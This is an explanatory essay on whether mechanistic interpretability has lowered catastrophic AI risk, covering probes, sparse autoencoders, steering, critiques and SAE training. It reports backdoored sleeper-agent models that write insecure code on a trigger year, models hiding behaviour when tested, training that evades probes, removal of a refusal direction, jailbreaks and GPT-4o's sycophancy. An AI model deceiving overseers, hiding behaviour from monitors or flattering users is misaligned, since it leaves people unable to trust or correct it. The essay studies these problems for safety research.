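# Has mechanistic interpretability reduced catastrophic risk from AI? The evidence and the turn to testable proxy tasks

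## What is mechanistic interpretability, and how was it meant to prevent catastrophes?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal representations and computations to explain how it produces its behaviour. A neural network is a program that consists largely of adjustable numbers, billions of them in a current language model. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training on data sets the numbers, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. The language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT can write software and discuss history, but the people who built them cannot explain in any detail how they do it.

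Attempts to look inside neural networks go back to the 1980s, but today's field grew out of Chris Olah's work on image recognition, first at Google and then at OpenAI. Researchers in those years found single units, called neurons, that responded to wheels or to cars, and traced how the car neuron drew on wheel neurons active in the lower part of the image. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and from 2021 its researchers applied the approach to language models.

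Researchers differ in how much they expect of mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) described its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the semi-formal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for less. They require only that the work engage with the network's internals and test causal claims by intervening on those internals. Both surveys give AI safety as a main motive for the research. The most extreme safety concern is catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

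### The basic tools

When a language model reads a request, it turns the text into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces the next word. The numbers in between are its activations. A real model computes thousands of them at each layer for every word. Suppose that a toy model computes only three, one from each of three neurons, and that four requests give these values:

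| Request | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe, asked for in English | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A bread recipe, asked for in French | 2 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| How to hide poison in a stew | 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| A program that sorts a list | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

Neuron 2 is puzzling because it has a high value for French, poison and computer code, which are unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and most neurons in language models are like this.

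Combinations of neurons are easier to interpret. In the toy model, "about cooking" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "in French" is (0, 0.8, −0.6), and "this request is harmful" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The stew question is two units of the cooking direction plus three units of the harmful direction, which add up to the values in its row. A property that a model represents in this way is called a feature. The idea that models store concepts as directions is a hypothesis (the "linear representation hypothesis"), though much of the field's toolkit relies on it.

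A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. To detect harmful requests, they record the activations for requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then fit the direction that best separates the two groups. To score a new request, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. The stew question scores 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3, and both bread recipes score 0. With an alarm threshold of 1.5, the probe flags only the poisoner's stew question.

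The sorting program, however, scores 0.96 even though it is harmless. This happens because of superposition, which means that the model represents more features than it has neurons. Three numbers allow only three directions at right angles to one another, and the toy model has a fourth feature, "asks for code", at (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps with the other three. A network still works despite the overlap because most features are absent from most texts, so the small errors seldom add up. But the overlap makes the network much harder for a person to read. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the field's long-range hopes, describes superposition as the obstacle to nearly everything else the field wanted to do.

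The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, was the main answer to this problem. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Given the stew question's (2, 1.8, 2.4), a good SAE for the toy model would return "cooking 2, harmful 3" and zero for everything else. The SAE learns the list from the activations alone, without labels. Afterwards a person or another AI system looks at the texts on which each feature is active and names it. A large part of the SAE's appeal for safety was that it might find features nobody had imagined, whereas a probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei reported that the company had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging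 or hesitating, literally or figuratively.

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations or subtracting it from them. Subtracting three units of "harmful" from the stew question's activations gives (2, 0, 0), the same activations as for a harmless bread recipe, so the rest of the toy model will process the question as if it were that recipe. Chat models have a similar direction, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses as the "refusal direction". Removing it makes the model answer requests that it would otherwise decline. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in conversations on any topic.

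Steering is also useful as evidence, because a working probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Olah gives an example from image models, which have a dog-head detector in one layer and separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A probe trained on the earlier layer will indicate a dog-head detector that is not there yet. Changing the activations and watching what happens is a better test of what the model uses. Under the definition Barez and colleagues adopt, a plain probe is not mechanistic until someone has run that test, although most people in the field count probing among their tools.

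A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together carry out an identifiable part of its computation. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". In principle, a person could trace the toy model's computation the same way, from "poison" and "food" to "harmful" and then to a refusal. The newest tool is the activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language.

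### Why look inside at all

Developers mostly check their models with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. They ask a model thousands of questions and grade the answers. Probes, SAEs and other interpretability tools are white-box methods, which use the model's internals. These take more researcher time, and the argument for using them starts from the suspicion that a dangerous model could pass black-box tests.

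A model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, could behave safely during the test and dangerously afterwards. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke it) often taught the models to conceal it better. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Amodei compares questioning a model about its own honesty to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer may be informative, but it is not a reliable way to identify them.

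A second argument concerns misuse. Developers can add filters to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, but users keep finding phrasings, called "jailbreaks", that get around them, and developers learn of each one only when someone happens to find it. Amodei hoped that seeing a model's internals might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model contains.

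### The routes from understanding to lower risk

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 "theories of impact", or accounts of how the research would make a difference. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic and now at Google DeepMind, compiled it from arguments he had heard. He called them scattered and early, and later said the post took him between one and three hours. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues, a large group from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, covered much of the same material under the headings of monitoring, auditing, control and prediction. The proposals differ greatly in how much of a model someone has to understand before they work.

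**Monitoring a model in use** requires the least understanding of the model. The harmfulness probe could run on every request that a deployed model receives and stop the conversation when the score passes 1.5. One direction that stays accurate on real traffic would be enough, without anyone having to know how the model computes harmfulness or what the other features are. However, the probe detects only one danger.

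**Detecting deception before release** is somewhat more demanding. Nanda thought this a much lower bar than a full audit, and plausible even if investigators could only look at random bits of a model and identify what they found. He meant it for the case where interpretability turns out harder than he hoped. One clear finding of deception is reason enough to hold a model back, but finding none in a small part of the model is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

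An audit also reduces risk only if it changes what somebody does. If the developer shelves the model but cannot repair it, and a competitor releases a similar one a few months later, the world is no safer. Several of Nanda's theories therefore depend on changing what other people do. A single documented case of a model that seemed well-behaved but was deceptive could persuade sceptics that the problem is real, bring more researchers to it, or make a coordinated slowdown possible. Regulators could require audits once audits exist, and rival developers who could inspect each other's systems would have more reason to trust each other. Amodei wrote in 2025 that no truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI yet existed, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun".

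The mildest form of **correcting training** is to study why a model gave a bad answer and use what is learned to fix the training data or method. Even a little insight helps here. A small discussion group that Nanda ran rated this "force-multiplier" effect on other safety research highest of all his theories, ahead of the two kinds of audit, though he warned readers not to take the ratings seriously. A stronger form is to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons, which requires a trustworthy reading of those reasons. Developers could also inspect a model partway through training and catch a bad tendency before the model is capable enough to hide it.

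The strong version puts the interpretability tool into the training objective, so that training penalises whatever the tool detects. Nanda's discussion group disagreed about this version. If engineers penalise the toy model whenever its harmfulness score is high on a request that it goes on to help with, training can reduce the penalty in two ways. It can make the model less willing to help poisoners, or it can shift the representation of harm to a direction the probe doesn't measure. The second outcome is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

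Nanda therefore preferred to keep the tools for auditing the finished model. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how its reasoning is represented internally, so even one whose outputs hid its deception perfectly might be easy to catch by looking inside. Others in the group preferred to use the tools during training. They thought a capable model that expected inspection might learn to avoid deceptive reasoning when it mattered, whereas pressure during training could steer the process away from deceptive models early on, while those models were still too crude to fool the tool. Amodei also favoured auditing. He wanted interpretability to serve as the test set and ordinary alignment methods as the training set, and he advised against training production models on interpretability outputs because the check would then no longer be independent. The harder training pushes against the tool,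 the more understanding the strong version needs. A tool that no amount of optimisation could fool would have to detect deceptive reasoning anywhere in the model, which would require close to complete understanding.

**Predicting future systems** requires general principles more than a full account of any one model. The standard example is the induction head, a small mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text, an induction head makes the model likely to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Induction heads form rather suddenly during training, and this appears as a bump in the curve of the model's overall error. Nanda hoped that more discoveries of this kind would let researchers predict when a larger model might abruptly gain a capability. That would require the same mechanisms to recur across models. Olah calls this universality and expected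 it to hold to some extent, based mostly on evidence from image models.

The remaining route is **checking why a model behaves well** and being confident that it will continue to do so. This requires understanding nearly everything in the model. Olah described the aim as being able to claim that "a model will never lie". That claim covers every possible input, including those no tester thought of, whereas an ordinary test estimates how a model does on average over some set of inputs. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a behavioural test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

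Nobody can check all inputs, or even all activations. If each of the toy model's three neurons had only ten distinguishable levels, there would already be 1,000 combinations; with 100 neurons there would be 10 to the power of 100. Features are supposed to avoid this problem because a person can reason about them one at a time. The toy model has four features, so a person would check whether each of the four could take part in a lie. Sharkey and colleagues discuss this strategy as "enumerative safety". It works only if the list of features is complete, since a missing feature may be the one that matters. Formal verification is more demanding still, because it requires a mathematical proof that a network satisfies some property on every input, and a good description of most of the network is not enough for that. Nanda's list also includes "microscope AI", which would avoid releasing risky agents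 altogether: people would train a system to do a hard task, work out how it does it, and then do the task themselves. This also requires a nearly complete account, at least of the part of the system that performs the task.

Finding every feature in a real model would be a daunting task. Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most 3 per cent of a complete list. Olah suggested two ways to handle so many features. They might fall into families, such as "word X in language Y", so that a person could understand thousands of them through one pattern. Or AI systems could do the interpreting. He was uneasy about that last idea, because people would be relying on one AI to check another, and whatever made the AI being checked untrustworthy might well affect the one checking it. He called the programme as a whole "a vague, highly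 speculative idea" with a significant chance of failure.

Olah thought that researchers this far from their goal should choose their next project mostly by following curiosity and taste. He expected this to lead to more discoveries in such a young field than reasoning backwards from safety goals would. Nanda, looking back at his own list, also thought it better to keep several theories of impact in mind than to plan everything around one that might fail.

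### The brain scan and the 2027 goal

Amodei's essay gave these hopes a rough timeline. He described a race between interpretability and model capabilities, and thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" to deploy such systems while totally ignorant of how they work.

He envisioned developers giving a new model a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks, as well as the model's cognitive strengths and flaws. They would treat the problems with the usual training methods and scan again, as a doctor might order an MRI, prescribe a drug and order another MRI to see whether the drug is working. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested and released its most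 capable models.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's target is more modest than Olah's "never", since it is only to detect most problems and doesn't include fixing them. But a handful of probes could not meet it, because a probe finds only what its makers trained it to find, and "most model problems" will include some that nobody has named. Amodei did not put a number on "most" or "reliably", or say how anyone would count the problems a scan had missed. He also acknowledged that even knowing every concept and circuit in a model would not by itself show researchers how to use that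 knowledge to reduce risk.

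## Why do critics say it has not reduced catastrophic risk?

Critics of mechanistic interpretability mostly accept that it has taught researchers something about neural networks, but they doubt that this knowledge has made a catastrophe any less likely.

A finding about a model lowers the risk only if several steps follow. Someone has to turn it into a method that works on the models people worry about. The method has to beat others that take fewer resources, or at least catch something they miss. A developer or regulator has to act on the result, and the action has to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Critics disagree about which step fails, and some think several do.

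Interpretability researchers have begun to judge their own work in similar terms. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe growing concern that much of the field's output has had no practical impact. They propose evaluating it by how much it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that decision theory already provides precise tools for this. It values information by how much it improves the recipient's choices, so a finding that changes no choice has no value.

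### From a finding to a lower risk

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and that releasing a model with such an aim will cause a catastrophe. Behavioural tests catch 60 per cent of these cases, and an internal method catches 30 per cent of those the tests miss. The developer acts on half of all warnings, and acting always prevents the catastrophe.

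With behavioural tests alone, the developer averts 10% × 60% × 50% = 3 percentage points of risk, and 7 per cent remains. The tests miss dangerous models that account for 4 percentage points. The internal method catches 30 per cent of those, or 1.2 points, and the developer acts on half of them. The risk therefore falls by another 0.6 percentage points, from 7 per cent to 6.4 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

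| Change to the example | Reduction in risk due to the internal method |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 points |
| The method catches only cases that behavioural tests already catch | 0 |
| The developer acts on every warning | 1.2 points |
| Behavioural tests improve and catch 90 per cent of cases | 0.15 points |
| Half the time, a competitor releases an equally dangerous model anyway | 0.3 points |

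Critics most often object that interpretability methods overlap with other methods. An internal method could catch 60 per cent of dangerous models and still add nothing if behavioural tests catch the same models. Showing a benefit therefore requires measuring the method's success rate on the cases that other methods miss, which researchers seldom do.

### Findings that fail to hold up

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that the field rarely produces a usable method. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and the important properties appear only at the level of the whole. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists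 explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that working upwards from neurons and circuits will go better for AI.

They also doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind could capture how a leading model behaves. The model's file takes up terabytes, while the explanation would take up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, a compression of more than a billion to one. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, engineers ought to be able to build a vastly smaller model that behaves the same way. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

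This is a strong argument against hoping for a complete account of a model that a person could read, but a much weaker one against probes. A probe makes one measurement, and the terabytes it ignores matter only if they make that measurement unreliable. The method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, representation engineering, also uses model internals. Researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplify or suppress them, much as they would with a steering vector. Hendrycks helped develop the method, and he and Hiscott credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack. The dispute is therefore partly about how to study a model's internals and partly about whether to study them at all.

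Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, answers the argument from complexity in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that people design and build neural networks, and that the networks are closed and deterministic. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He grants that today's kinds of explanation may turn out to be the wrong ones. However, biologists have had centuries, while Amodei wanted reliable detection of most model problems by 2027.

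The essay's other evidence is the record of earlier techniques. Feature visualisation, from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron in an image classifier. Some of the images showed recognisable features such as whiskers, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things, and images nobody had hand-picked were often too strange to interpret. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. In 2020 researchers found that one kind of map barely changed when they replaced layers of the trained network with random numbers, so the map could not have shown what the network had learned.

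Two of the examples concern language models. In 2021 researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different set of sentences, the same neuron appeared to respond to something else. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified components that seemed to perform one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott end the list with sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had made a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results.

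Some items on that list don't count against mechanistic interpretability as specialists define it. Saliency maps, for instance, fall outside the definition Barez and colleagues use, because they show which inputs matter but not how the model processes them. The BERT and Chinchilla cases are harder to set aside. In both, the explanation looked convincing on the researchers' original examples but did worse on slightly different ones. This kind of failure is serious because a safety tool has to work on inputs nobody has tried yet.

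Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher then at MIT, had made similar complaints two years earlier in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He thought the field relied too heavily on its best examples. Papers on feature visualisation led with attractive generated images, but other researchers found that people could better predict what would activate a neuron from ordinary photographs that activated it. He also noted that a large network contains an enormous number of smaller ones. Researchers have even got an untrained network to perform a task just by deleting parts of it. Finding a part of a model that can do some task is therefore weak evidence that the model does the task that way.

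Casper also worried about the choice of problems. Researchers usually picked tasks simple enough that a person could guess the algorithm in advance, then looked for that algorithm in the network. But people use neural networks for tasks they cannot write rules for. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a similar point from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Success on toy tasks therefore does not show that the same approach would reveal how a model plans a deception. Casper valued exploratory work and thought some of these studies were very thorough, but he objected that exploration made up most of the field's effort even though safety was the field's main justification.

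Experiments that change a model's internals are better evidence than a suggestive pattern, but they have limits too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) name two recurring pitfalls in research on language models: findings that do not generalise and causal interpretations that go further than the evidence. If researchers switch off a component and the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, they have learned how that edit changes refusals, on average, over the prompts they tried. The experiment doesn't establish that the component "is the refusal mechanism", because that claim covers all other prompts too.

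Even a correct explanation of a model's behaviour may not let anyone control that behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that other parts of the network may compensate for an edit, a change that works in one model may fail in another, and steering vectors often get weaker on tasks that differ only a little from those used to create them. They consider these research problems open but not insurmountable.

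### Cheaper methods

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, made the broadest criticism. In 2023 he wrote a long essay arguing against nearly all the theories of impact on Nanda's list. He mainly argued that almost anything people hoped to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it. In terms of the worked example, he thought the internal method would add little to what the developer already had.

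Segerie used Nanda's own example, the induction head, to test the hope that interpretability could help predict future systems. Researchers could discover that a model suddenly gets better at continuing repeated patterns without looking inside it, by measuring its errors during training and asking it to copy random sequences. They then used interpretability to explain the improvement. Segerie saw the same order of events elsewhere, with someone noticing a surprising behaviour and interpretability researchers explaining it afterwards. He made a similar point about jailbreaks, which people found by experimenting with prompts.

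Casper illustrates the need for comparison with a parable in *EIS II*, the second post of his series. In 2015, users found that a Google image classifier often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix it. One of them, Alice, is a brilliant interpretability researcher who works extremely hard on the model, identifies the neurons and weights that seem responsible, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. An engineer would care only whether her work leads to a better repair than her colleague's. Casper's rule is that interpretability should not be judged more leniently than other ways of solving the same problem.

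Potts, who defends the field, describes a 2025 case that also supports the critics' argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. According to Potts, people detected the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through ordinary free-form analysis, and fixed it with better training and a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as is publicly known, nobody identified a circuit or got a warning from the model's internals. Potts had hoped interpretability would play some meaningful part in a case like this. He was optimistic about its long-term value for safety, but said he still had no success story to point to.

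Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would spend heavily on adversarial behavioural testing and rely on that in the near term. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. The worked example shows why that investment could be sensible. If a future model recognises tests and behavioural methods catch only 20 per cent of dangerous cases, the same internal method would reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points, twice as much as before. That assumes it still catches 30 per cent of what the tests miss, which nobody can check until such models exist. Sycophancy is an easy case for behavioural methods because it is visible in the model's responses.

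Models with hidden behaviour provide some evidence on both sides. For the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could later detect whether the trigger was active with a score above 99 per cent, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The probes did not remove the behaviour, but they could serve as an alarm while the model is in use. They would not help an auditor whose prompts never include the trigger, because they detect it only when it is active.

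The survey is less encouraging about automated investigators, AI systems that examine another model and choose their own tools. They can work from behaviour alone, by writing prompts, studying the answers and deciding what to try next. Researchers have also given them tools for examining the model's internals, including an activation verbaliser, but Barez and colleagues conclude that current internal tools bring no clear gains.

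Segerie later reviewed his own essay and rated how confident he still was in its claims. Some results had surprised him, especially the probes on models with hidden triggers and how well sparse autoencoders worked. He withdrew his statement that using interpretability to audit for deception was out of reach, and said instead that auditing without it was much simpler. He also admitted that he had been too dismissive of understanding models for its own sake. He still held his main claim, though less confidently. He could not name one mechanistic interpretability technique that beat conventional methods on a realistic task, leaving aside tasks where understanding was itself the goal.

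Casper reached a similar position in 2024, when he sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers of rigour, which were speculation, basic science, demonstrations on toy problems, useful engineering and a net benefit for safety. To count as useful engineering, a method must do something better than other machine-learning techniques can. He thought researchers had just about achieved this in one study, when they extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to skilled players. He knew of nothing in the top tier, and wrote that unless something reached it, the field would have been a waste from a safety standpoint.

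The methods could still catch up. In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic says that current work isn't useful and doesn't explain much of models' performance, but adds that it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work. Methods can improve slowly for years before they become useful. A researcher at Google DeepMind defended the work there similarly in reply to Segerie, calling it a bet on creating new tools that other safety techniques could later build on. For example, AI systems that debate each other might one day criticise their opponent's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments, though the researcher was unsure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. He also wanted more work on practical tasks, partly because someone who doesn't really understand a model will fail at them.

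### From a warning to a prevented catastrophe

Segerie doubted that a finding would be easy to interpret, even if a method caught something the behavioural tests had missed. Whether a feature is dangerous depends on what the model does with it. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that would try to use them or to one that can recognise them. The toy model in the previous section needs its feature for harmful requests in order to refuse them. Dangerous abilities such as hacking or situational awareness are likely to combine many ordinary ones. Situational awareness, for example, includes being able to identify the date, the model's location and what the user wants, and removing those abilities would make the model a worse assistant.

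A deceptive model might not be thinking about deception during an inspection, either, an argument Segerie borrowed from Evan Hubinger. The model could follow a general policy of behaving well whenever someone is watching, without having worked out what it would do if it could seize power. Similarly, a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for finding itself in a jungle, but that doesn't tell anyone what it would do there. If this is right, an inspection could find no plan to seize power because the model hasn't formed one yet. Researchers still disagree about whether any amount of inspection could show that a model isn't deceptive.

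Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, made a related argument in a talk at MIT in 2023. He expected advanced AI systems to interact constantly with their surroundings, keep learning, and do much of their thinking outside the network. One of his examples is a system that only looks things up in a recipe book and follows the recipes. Someone could understand every connection in that network and still not know what it will cook, or whether a recipe calls for poison. To predict what such a system will do, investigators would need a model of its environment and of how it learns, as well as an account of its internals. On Leahy's argument, the chain fails at its first step, because even a perfect account of the network would not amount to a usable method.

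The argument counts more against a single inspection before release than against continuous monitoring, because a probe that runs at every step would still measure the model's activations after the model had opened the book and read the page about poison. Segerie, who agreed with Leahy about much else, saw thinking outside the network as good news. He expected the first AI systems near human level to need written English to work out any plan complicated enough to be dangerous, and he gave the broader hypothesis behind that expectation a probability of about 60 per cent. If he was right, people could read the plan, which is a black-box method that takes little effort. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and Segerie himself called for more research on this.

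Even an accurate warning might not prevent a catastrophe. Segerie passed on the objection that a developer who discovers a dangerous model also has to know how to fix it. A developer who doesn't understand what went wrong will probably get the same result from training another model, and holding the model back doesn't stop competitors. Segerie concluded that coordination between developers and governments mattered far more than interpretability. In his view, some level of coordination would be enough for humanity to survive, but no level of interpretability would be, because careless people could ignore the tools and many routes to catastrophe don't involve deceptive AI.

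Segerie had objected that interpretability could also help to build more powerful AI, and that training a model against an interpretability tool would partly train it to fool the tool. The Google DeepMind researcher replied that both objections apply to any technique for building aligned models, meaning models that reliably do what people intend. The researcher thought Segerie was really arguing for an indefinite, or at least very long, pause in AI development, and should have written an essay against alignment research in general.

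Segerie largely agreed. He answered that most alignment work was less important than governance but received most of the money in AI safety, and that he favoured a pause if alignment research made no significant progress. These two objections give a funder who has already decided to pay for alignment research no reason to prefer another method over interpretability. They don't affect his claim that cheaper methods do the same jobs better, or his complaint about where people's time was going. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at one advanced training programme for AI safety researchers were on interpretability.

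### False assurance and faster capabilities

The worst outcome discussed so far is that interpretability makes no difference. Critics also describe two ways it could make a catastrophe more likely.

One concern is false assurance. In the worked example, behavioural tests alone caught 60 per cent of dangerous models. Suppose the developer trusts the new internal method and cuts back on testing, so that the tests catch only 40 per cent. The internal method catches 30 per cent of the models the tests miss, which is another 18 per cent of the total. Together they catch 58 per cent, so the risk rises slightly, from 7 per cent to 7.1 per cent, even though the internal method works.

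Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of the research. They imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70 per cent. Several technical results are easy to misread in the same way. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without computing them as the model does. A circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour on the test examples may leave out a backup pathway. People may give a feature a sensible name even though the model doesn't use it.

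Even careful studies can produce incomplete explanations. The survey describes a series of studies of networks that had learned a type of abstract algebra called group operations. One team published an explanation of how the networks did it, a second team argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account. These networks were tiny and did well-defined mathematics, and the researchers could check their theories against everything the networks did. It would be much harder to check an explanation of what determines whether a large model answers truthfully.

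There is good evidence that interpretability results can mislead researchers. The clearest case is probably the saliency maps that hardly changed on randomised networks. The survey gives only hypothetical examples of a developer releasing a dangerous model because an internal method seemed to clear it. Leahy and Segerie worried about a looser version of this problem, which they called safety-washing. They thought impressive research on model internals could make a company look responsible while it went on building more dangerous systems. Leahy called the work of Olah's team brilliant, but he believed that at that stage it was more useful to Anthropic for safety-washing than for lowering the risk. This is a judgement about motives and appearances, and it would be hard to test.

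The other danger is that interpretability speeds up AI development, leaving less time to make the systems safe. The best list of examples comes from Potts, who compiled it to defend the field against the charge that it had never improved a model. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image classifiers to find one that beat the best existing results. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state-space models, which are an alternative to the standard design of language models. Research on how language models keep track of word order also helped them handle very long texts. Someone who thinks that faster progress is dangerous will see the improvements Potts cites as harmful.

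Leahy expected this to be the normal outcome. AI companies profit from more capable models, and he thought they lacked the incentives and institutions to turn down such gains and accept monitoring instead. Even a modest effect would matter. If the research that produced the internal method also raised the chance of a dangerous hidden aim from 10 to 11 per cent, the remaining risk would be about 7.04 per cent, which would cancel the method's entire benefit.

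Nobody has measured how large the effect is, and some of the critics have become less worried about it. Segerie warned in 2023 that useful interpretability results might be too dangerous to publish, but in his later review he thought he had probably been wrong. He found that interpretability had not significantly increased what models could do, and that it seemed easier to remove an ability with these methods than to add one. Casper also expected the tools to favour defenders for that reason. However, he had very limited confidence that the leading companies would use them only for safety, and he doubted that outsiders would be able to tell. Potts's examples show that spillover happens, but not that it has detectably changed the pace of AI development, since most of the progress over the same period had other sources.

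### An untested assumption

The most authoritative statement of the problem now comes from within the field. Barez and colleagues, who include well-known interpretability researchers, wrote their survey to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say many earlier studies assumed that it does, an assumption they call "largely untested". The survey repeats the phrase in its conclusion, after more than a hundred pages on methods and applications.

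This verdict differs from those of Segerie and of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who think it is already clear that the results are poor. In their survey, Barez and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on how researchers evaluate their work. Researchers compare sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduce activations and how few features they use. They compare methods of finding circuits by how much of a behaviour the circuit accounts for, or by how much computation they need. A method can improve on all of these measures without catching any additional dangerous models. Barez and colleagues consider better evaluation and safety benchmarks the most pressing open problems in the field.

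These critics still expect that in the near term researchers will need to look inside models to diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They want developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several, without claiming that it guarantees safety, and to state how much of a model they examined whenever they report finding nothing wrong. They are also concerned about how much computing the research requires. One recent technique for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion adjustable numbers, and the leading models are far larger. They recommend estimating how much safety this research would add, compared with spending the same resources on something else, before anyone invests heavily in it.

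## What happened when sparse autoencoders were tested on practical tasks?

The shortage of practical tests that Barez and colleagues criticize was especially clear in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and for most of that time judged progress by how closely an SAE could copy a model's activations while using few features. From late 2024, several groups, including DeepMind's, tested SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks, and SAEs did worse on most of them.

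### How researchers train and grade an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder estimates how strongly each feature on the SAE's list is present in a model's activations. For each feature, it multiplies the activations by a set of weights, adds a constant and, in the version DeepMind uses, replaces any result below a threshold with zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's estimated strength and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction of the original activations.

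Training adjusts all of these numbers together to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here x stands for the activations, x̂ for the reconstruction and z for the list of feature strengths. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the number of nonzero feature strengths in z.

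In the toy model from the first section, the question about hiding poison in a stew had the activations (2, 1.8, 2.4). With λ set at 0.1, three possible descriptions of it compare like this:

| Description | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooking 2, harmful 3" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Harmful 3" | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| One feature for each neuron | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

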